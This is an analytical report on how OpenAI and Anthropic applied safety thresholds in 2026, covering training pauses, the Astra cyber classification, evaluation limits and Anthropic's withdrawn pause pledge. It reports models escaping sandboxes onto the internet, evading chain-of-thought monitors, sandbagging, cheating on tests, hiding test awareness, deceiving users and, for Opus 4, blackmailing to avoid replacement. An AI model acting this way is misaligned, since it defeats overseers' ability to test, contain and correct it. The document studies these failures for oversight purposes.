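Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During that pause, it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and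 extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved.

Anthropic disclosed break-outs by its own models at around the same time, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations.

No published criterion had required OpenAI's two-week pause or set its length. The company worked out what it needed to fix after it had stopped. That is reasonable in an emergency, but it meant that nobody outside the company could have predicted when training would resume or objected that it had resumed too soon.

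### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in when its Astra model, which had played no part in it, did unexpectedly well on cyber tests. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began to monitor Astra's tool use across the company, and voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release.

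The partial pause was still delaying work on 18 August, when OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research first in line. The monitoring also required computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra because its new safety and security requirements were in place. It still held back some smaller experimental runs.

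Four days later, on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. When experts had tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, it had found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In a separate test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed about a fifth as often as Sol, before counting the separate filters that check for misuse. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

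To check for a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, testers took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. By then it had concluded that its protections were adequate, so the halt that its framework requires for a Critical model effectively started and ended with the 1 September announcement. Any actual pause came earlier, while OpenAI was still unsure of the classification. Pausing at that stage is better than waiting for certainty, and it resembles what Anthropic did with Opus 4. However, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had no written standard for what to do when it was unsure.

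OpenAI released Astra despite finding a weakness in one of its protections, the monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the working notes it produces before it answers or acts). Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in those notes. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* highlighted concerns about this when the model came out.

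The company responds that Astra evaded the monitors largely when testers had instructed it to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but flags are ambiguous evidence about a model that can sometimes avoid them. The tests with tempting targets are more convincing because they measured what the model did.

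### The missing update

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before Astra reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was in progress. But when OpenAI classified Astra two weeks later, its announcement linked to the page that introduced version 2 in April 2025. No newer version seems to have come out since.

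OpenAI's August posts specify isolated test environments, tighter network restrictions and wider monitoring. This is arguably what the framework meant by specifying safeguards for Critical, so OpenAI could say with some justification that it did the work without changing the document. It matters less that the rules were in a blog post than that the posts don't state how well the safeguards have to perform. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent was a comfortable pass or a narrow one, or whether 85 per cent would also have been enough.

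### The September pause

On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, an agent that OpenAI had meant to keep off the live internet reached a public chatbot service during a training run. OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model couldn't get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

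According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand.

This time OpenAI published its conditions for resuming during the pause. It would first verify that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions, then have testers attack the system again. These conditions were more specific than anything in its framework about ending a halt, although OpenAI again decided whether it had met them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

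OpenAI decided never to resume training the model that had got online. The company could have argued that further training would fix the problem, since the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also announced that it would delay a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the GPT-6 Astra model it had released at the start of the month. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reports that the new model tended to act beyond what users had asked for and was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra.

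OpenAI delayed a new model over security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong, but such an agent may also look for a way round a security restriction.

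The bar Jain mentioned was not a capability threshold, since OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for deception or for exceeding instructions. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for such behaviour either when the company released Opus 4 in 2025, even though the model had resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one test, threatening to leak an engineer's private information to avoid being replaced. A contrived test is weaker evidence than a pattern in ordinary work, so the two decisions aren't directly comparable. Still, OpenAI was willing to hold back a model for its conduct when no published rule required it to.

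The timing was awkward for OpenAI, since its annual developer conference opened the next day and would have been an obvious place to show a new model. But AI executives also met President Trump the next day, so looking careful had some value. Fladgate described the release as cancelled, while OpenAI has presented it as needing more time.

### New requirements and worried employees

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, turns several of the summer's emergency measures into standing requirements. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also requires safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and tests the barriers around its research systems by having teams of its strongest models try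 to break out.

The company has also built a better way to stop a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the new requirements, describes a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own switch. This is much faster than two hours, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

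OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group will review.

Six days later, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at the two companies. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the models had reportedly been difficult or even impossible to control.

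Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security.

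The sources were anonymous, and alarmed people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But they had seen models that outsiders cannot test, and their account of hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI had published about Astra.

Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was using an unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release. Not releasing the model protects the public from misuse, but offers much less protection if the model itself misbehaves on Anthropic's systems.

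### Whether the thresholds worked

The cases differ in what prompted each company to act and in how much it stopped.

| Case | What prompted it | What stopped | How long | What allowed the company to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possible crossing of the weapons threshold | Nothing | Not applicable | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability, with no threshold for it | General release | About two months | A safer version |
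| OpenAI's training, July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger security, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour |
| Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber ability | Release; internal work that missed the new security requirements | 27 days from warning to release | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |
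| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Agent reached the live internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days; permanently for one model | A verified fix and further testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding instructions | Release | OpenAI still cited it in November as a model it had held back | OpenAI's own safety standards |

The best evidence that thresholds work comes from August, when OpenAI, on suspicion alone, slowed down a model it badly wanted to sell. Axios suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. The safeguards that followed were expensive and, on OpenAI's tests, considerably better than the old ones. Having a promise on record probably helped too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman,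 who wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own promise to pause, said on 14 August that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

A sceptic could read the same events as a product launch that the threshold barely affected. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, Altman was already saying that the company was working to make it generally available and didn't want to keep powerful models "to a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in record amounts. OpenAI restarted its large training run before it had finished classifying Astra, and released Astra two days after finishing the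 classification. It never published the standard it used to judge the safeguards.

Some of this criticism is unfair. The two-day figure is misleading because engineers had been strengthening the safeguards for weeks. Commercial pressure is also unlikely to have decided everything, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its own conference. Altman also announced on 12 September that the company was delaying its share sale until 2027 because of safety concerns.

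The sceptic has a stronger case about what "Critical" now means. OpenAI had associated that level with halting development, but it now mainly determines which customers get access and under what protections. On 5 November OpenAI released another model at that level, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, and CNA reports that OpenAI planned to include all approved customers of its most advanced security service within weeks. There is a good argument for the release. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker, Mozilla, had begun to fix. Keeping the model from defenders would have left such flaws for an attacker to find.

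The incidents led to broader stops than the thresholds did, even though thresholds are meant to prompt action before anything goes wrong. After the July break-in and the September escape, OpenAI paused whole categories of work, and it permanently gave up only the model that had got onto the internet. Reaching the two thresholds in the table led to safeguards and, in Astra's case, a partial pause. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the companies thought about building larger models safely.

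The Astra threshold probably made OpenAI improve its safeguards sooner, but there's no good evidence that it would have blocked the release if those safeguards had fallen short. The length of the delay is also uncertain, because the planned release date was unclear even when OpenAI announced the slowdown. If the company had always intended to launch in early September, responding to the threshold took some computing power and engineering time, but if it had intended to launch in mid-August, doing so delayed the release by weeks in a very competitive market. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the original date, its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the test results that would have led it to decide against release.

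## Why a threshold can be crossed without being noticed

Those test results would show outsiders where OpenAI had set its bar, but not whether its tests can detect a dangerous model. OpenAI writes that it designs its testing to detect the capability levels in its framework, and every capability threshold depends on tests that can detect when a model reaches it. The test has to measure the right ability and get the model to show all of it, testers have to run it before the model can do damage, and the model has to behave in the test as it would in use. If any of these conditions fails, a model can cross a threshold while its developer believes that it hasn't.

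Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that it had become harder to test models reliably before release, because they more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

### What a score measures

A benchmark that nearly every model passes is saturated, so it can no longer show which models are more capable. METR's main test is close to this point. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements in that range unstable. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A company that set a threshold at 40 hours could not use this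 test to tell whether a model had crossed it.

Cheating can make a score meaningless even when the tasks are hard enough. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it above 270 hours. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the figures robust. METR's range for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was much narrower, at 75 to 350 minutes.

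None of the three ways of counting is clearly right, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can solve the task. METR still believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on judgement rather than measurement.

Models other than Sol also cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. It ran 475 tests on each of five models, and all five tried to cheat, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that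 they often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI's staff therefore read the test records by hand before publishing a capability result, which is slow.

Test questions and answers posted online can also leak into the next model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. This error is fairly safe for a capability threshold, because it makes the model look more able than it is. Leaks are more dangerous for tests of behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer, without ever mentioning in their reasoning that they were taking a test.

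A sound test can also miss problems that matter in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks.

### Bad luck on a short test

Suppose Calder, the invented company, decides that a model has crossed its hacking threshold if it can complete half of all tasks at a certain difficulty. Testers give a new model 20 such tasks and it completes 8, or 40 per cent. That looks safely below the threshold. But a model whose true success rate is exactly 50 per cent will sometimes do this badly by chance:

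P(8 or fewer) = [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 8)] / 2^20 = 263,950 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.25

A model that had reached the threshold would therefore score 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

A longer test reduces this problem. On 200 tasks, the same model would score 40 per cent or lower only about 3 times in 1,000, if its results on different tasks are independent. But experts have to write and check every task, and the hardest tasks, which matter most for a threshold, are the most expensive to make. METR's longest range has only five tasks, and a model that truly succeeds half the time would fail at least four of them 19 per cent of the time. AISI has released a tool that helps a little by testing more where results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise.

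### Abilities the testers don't find

Testers can underestimate a model if they get less out of it than its users will, and adding more tasks to the test doesn't fix this. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to work through a problem. A user with a bigger budget than the testers may therefore get better results from the same model. If a model finds a working attack on 10 per cent of its attempts, a tester who allows only one attempt will record a success rate of 10 per cent. A hacker who can check each result and make 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

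The wording of a question can also affect a model's score. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions, which they chose for their performance and cost on GPT-4.1. When Li and colleagues chose questions for each model separately, scores rose by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is more than the difference they found between the best Anthropic and OpenAI models.

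A developer can leave a margin for undiscovered ability, but nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic's 2023 policy used fixed numbers, including a sixfold buffer. The company dropped them in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how far below a threshold a model should be.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments, frontier models have done this selectively when told to, and some have done it unprompted. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a detection method that psychologists use on people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on a test with four choices should get about a quarter of the answers right, so someone who gets almost none right must know the answers and be avoiding them. Small language models told to underperform didn't avoid the right answers in this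 way. They favoured certain answer positions, which can leave a score close to what guessing would produce.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set up a contest in which one team prepared models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team had to work out which ones. To win, the second team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was hiding its abilities and no more than 50 per cent confident that any honest model was, with evidence that a referee could follow. Real evaluators have a harder job because nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right.

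OpenAI's framework treats sandbagging as a subject for further research and lists two potential responses. Testers could use a method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. Both are sensible, but testers have to suspect sandbagging first, and to set the limit they need some results from the model at full effort.

### Tests that come too late

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the best models improve by about 70 per cent in six months. Anthropic publishes its general risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or risky. It once required full assessments every three months, but found that this forced its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

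A model can also do something dangerous for the first time during a test, as with the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's cyber tests. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned some safety filters off. The actions took place on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026, during 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to AISI's technical paper as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. They targeted real people and organisations but failed, and AISI knows of no harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, the last of the four days.

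AISI had reasons for these conditions, since testers can't see how a model would use the internet if it has no access. But testers have to decide how securely to contain a model before they know what it can do. They should probably contain it as if it had already crossed the threshold they are testing for, which makes the test more expensive and less like real use.

### Models that recognise the test

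Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A model scoring 0.89, given one record of each kind, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 89 times in 100. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest. Because the models were asked directly, these scores don't measure whether they consider the question unprompted.

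Developers usually look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but those signs can become rarer even as the model gets better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI's results for two Anthropic models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent. The share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of being tested.

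Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether tools that read a model's internal activity could do better. They trained an open-weight model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a conversation for a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of tool they tried predicted the sign consistently better than chance, even though the researchers consider this an easy case. When a prompt reminded the model of the rule, it added the sign on more than 99 per cent of questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, but on only 5 per cent of a set of harmful requests. Safety tests that look like ordinary use may therefore still work, at least on a fairly small model.

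It is less clear whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one group found little effect on open-weight models' answers, while others found more refusals or fewer covert actions. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But the two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

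Tests can miss rare behaviour even if the model has no idea that anyone is watching. Suppose Calder runs 300 trials and its model never does anything harmful. To find the highest rate of harmful acts that is still reasonably compatible with this, Calder looks for the rate *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1 per cent. If customers use the model a million times, that would mean up to 10,000 harmful acts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, Calder would need about 3 million trials without a harmful act.

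This limits what anyone can conclude from real results such as AISI's search for models that sabotage safety research. AISI found no unprompted sabotage in any model it tested. But when it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Searching for the conditions that bring out bad behaviour is often more efficient than running more ordinary trials, but it doesn't show how often those conditions will arise in use.

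### Acting without proof

Developers can still add safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, without waiting for proof. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices making biological weapons.

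This approach catches more of the dangerous models but causes more false alarms. The table uses Calder's 20 hacking tasks to compare two rules for declaring a model safely below the 50 per cent threshold.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of clearance if the limit is 8 tasks | Chance of clearance if the limit is 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 80% |
| 30% | 89% | 42% |
| 40% | 60% | 13% |
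| 50% (at the threshold) | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 6% | 0.2% |

With the stricter limit, Calder would wrongly clear a model at the threshold only 2 per cent of the time, but it would also fail to clear a model with a true rate of 30 per cent more than half the time. With 200 tasks and a limit of 85, it would still clear a model at the threshold only 2 per cent of the time, and it would clear almost every model at 30 per cent. A company that wants to avoid needless delays therefore has a reason to pay for better testing.

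How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds. A filter on dangerous biology will annoy some legitimate researchers, while a halt could delay development by months. The test also becomes less informative as models improve. Eventually almost no new model will score low enough to be cleared, so nearly all will get the safeguards and the test will no longer affect the decision. That is tolerable for filters, which can become standard on every model. A rule that halted development on the same evidence would stop nearly every frontier model, and companies would be under great pressure to conclude that they could rule out the danger. So the approach works well for precautions that cause little disruption, but much less well as a stop criterion.

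### Moving the burden of proof

Anthropic now admits it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its first policy relied on tests chosen beforehand. It dropped them in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. One objection is that a company with no fixed test can always decide its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

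To address this, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, which is essentially a safety case. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A weak test favours release under an ordinary threshold, because a model can be released unless a test shows that it is dangerous, but it gives a developer only a weak argument for a safety case. If Calder's model completed 8 of 20 tasks, Calder would have to explain why that result ruled out a true rate of 50 per cent, which it couldn't do. Its 300 clean trials would support a claim that harmful acts occur less than about 1 per cent of the time, but nothing stronger.

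A safety case also has to account for models that recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims wherever a model is known to behave differently in tests than in use. Li and colleagues want developers to publish each safety result with a measure of how easily models can recognise the test.

A safety case can rest on a false assumption. In its safety case for the September training run, OpenAI assumed that the agent couldn't get onto the internet, but the agent did. Safety cases also work best in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where, as Jackson and colleagues note, engineers can specify and bound the ways a system might fail. Developers of general-purpose AI can't do this. Anthropic adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might be able to manipulate the evidence.

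Even so, the change is an improvement, because the company that could gather better evidence now bears the consequences when the evidence is poor. But it requires a reader who is willing to reject a bad argument.

### Who checks the answer

OpenAI and Anthropic each run their own tests and decide what the results mean. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

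Outside testers usually depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions and let it read the model's raw reasoning, which is good access by current standards. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this, and the published report was unflattering, so needing approval evidently doesn't keep all bad findings out, but readers can't know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

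Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need access to a model's inner workings to deal with models that recognize tests. It warns that without this access, governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. Apollo has a professional interest in better access, and Donnelly and colleagues' results with the tools they tried suggest that access alone won't solve the problem yet. Evaluators also need time. AISI worries that as developers release models faster, outside testers will have to skip the checks that make a result trustworthy.

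A second tester is most useful when different tests could lead to different conclusions about a model. Before release, OpenAI reported that Astra never went after the tempting targets in its tests. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale, AISI reported that in its own simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which tamper with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but customers had only OpenAI's reassuring result when they started using the model. California's plan for licensed evaluators with full access could produce such findings earlier, if the law required the evaluators to report before release and gave someone the power to act on their findings.

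## Whether one developer can keep a promise to stop

Even if evaluators find a dangerous ability in time, the developer still has to be willing to stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic promised in 2023 to do this, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy paired levels of model ability with sets of safeguards. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by thezvi, reprints an exchange in which an Anthropic researcher told a sceptic that this commitment was in big bold type on the second page.

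The promise had an exception from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. The policy's second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

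Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and moved its more demanding standards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also added three things:

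- Risk Reports estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.
- A set of promises depends on what competitors do.

The roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, nearly three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. The goal was to match the combined findings of hundreds of outside bug hunters. Meeting it took research effort but didn't require Anthropic to hold back a model, as the old promise was meant to do.

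Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a laboratory trial took so long that stronger models existed by the time it finished. Second, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Third, later levels might require safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as the top level on RAND's security scale, which RAND itself calls "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the later levels loosely, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

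### The case against stopping alone

Behind these reasons is an argument about competition, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does.
2. If one developer paused, its rivals would continue.
3. The developer that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research.
4. So a lone pause could leave the world less safe.

Hardly anyone disputes that the total risk depends on every developer, but each is still responsible for its own share. If a model sabotages safety research on Anthropic's computers, it makes little difference how careful OpenAI has been. thezvi objects that "reality does not grade on a curve", and cites Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, for the simpler moral point that nobody should impose a serious existential risk on the planet.

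The claim that rivals would continue is a forecast. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely. Some AI company employees evidently expect it too. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, described colleagues who believe less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

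However, a pause might change what rivals and governments do. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred action. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release won't have that effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), has replied to critics that there is no broad political will to slow AI down, and that overreaching can do harm. One critic answered that political will depends partly on what the leading developers tell the public. Events in 2026 partly support both sides. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, Anthropic said its models needed no pause, much as Karnofsky would have predicted. A month later, the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown.

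The claim about lost research is weaker for short pauses than for long ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If so, safety researchers could do useful work for months without a new model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also concedes that a company can pull its rivals towards better practices without leading, though he thinks leading helps. The claim would look much stronger after a two-year pause, because the company's researchers would be studying obsolete models and many of its customers would have left.

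A pause by one developer alone could raise the total risk. This supports relaxing safeguards after a less careful rival has pulled ahead, which the 2024 exception already allowed, but it doesn't obviously support giving up the promise in advance. thezvi complains that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal more gently, saying that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals' safeguards lagged, but now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

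The need for honesty justifies the change better than competitive pressure does. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced heavy burdens, or even a pause, if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, so it had a reason not to declare it. If it had used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that it added little risk, whether or not that was true. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer an open withdrawal to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

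The critics largely accept this. thezvi thanks Anthropic for saying so in advance, and Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims. They object that people relied on the promise, which was part of why some critics held back and some safety researchers took jobs at Anthropic. Thomas admits that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but he takes the angry reaction as a reason to avoid hard commitments. thezvi has the stronger argument on this point, because the only enforcement a voluntary promise has is the anger that follows when a company breaks it.

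### Three developers and half a point

The conclusion that a lone pause raises total risk also depends on how much worse the rivals become. Suppose that Calder, the invented developer, and two rivals each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe over the next few years. For risks this small, simple addition is close enough:

1 + 1 + 1 = 3

Calder pauses, which removes its point, and each rival's risk rises by *x*:

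2 × (1 + *x*) = 2 + 2*x*

This is less than 3 only if *x* is less than 0.5, so the pause lowers the total only if the danger from each rival rises by less than 50%.

A rise from 1 point to 1.5 for each rival is large. If lost safety research were the only cause, Calder's research would have to be removing a third of the risk the rivals would otherwise pose. The methods Calder has already published also remain available when it pauses, so only the research it fails to do during the pause counts.

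Two changes to the example help Anthropic's side. In general, the pause backfires when each rival's risk rises by more than:

risk removed by the pause ÷ number of rivals

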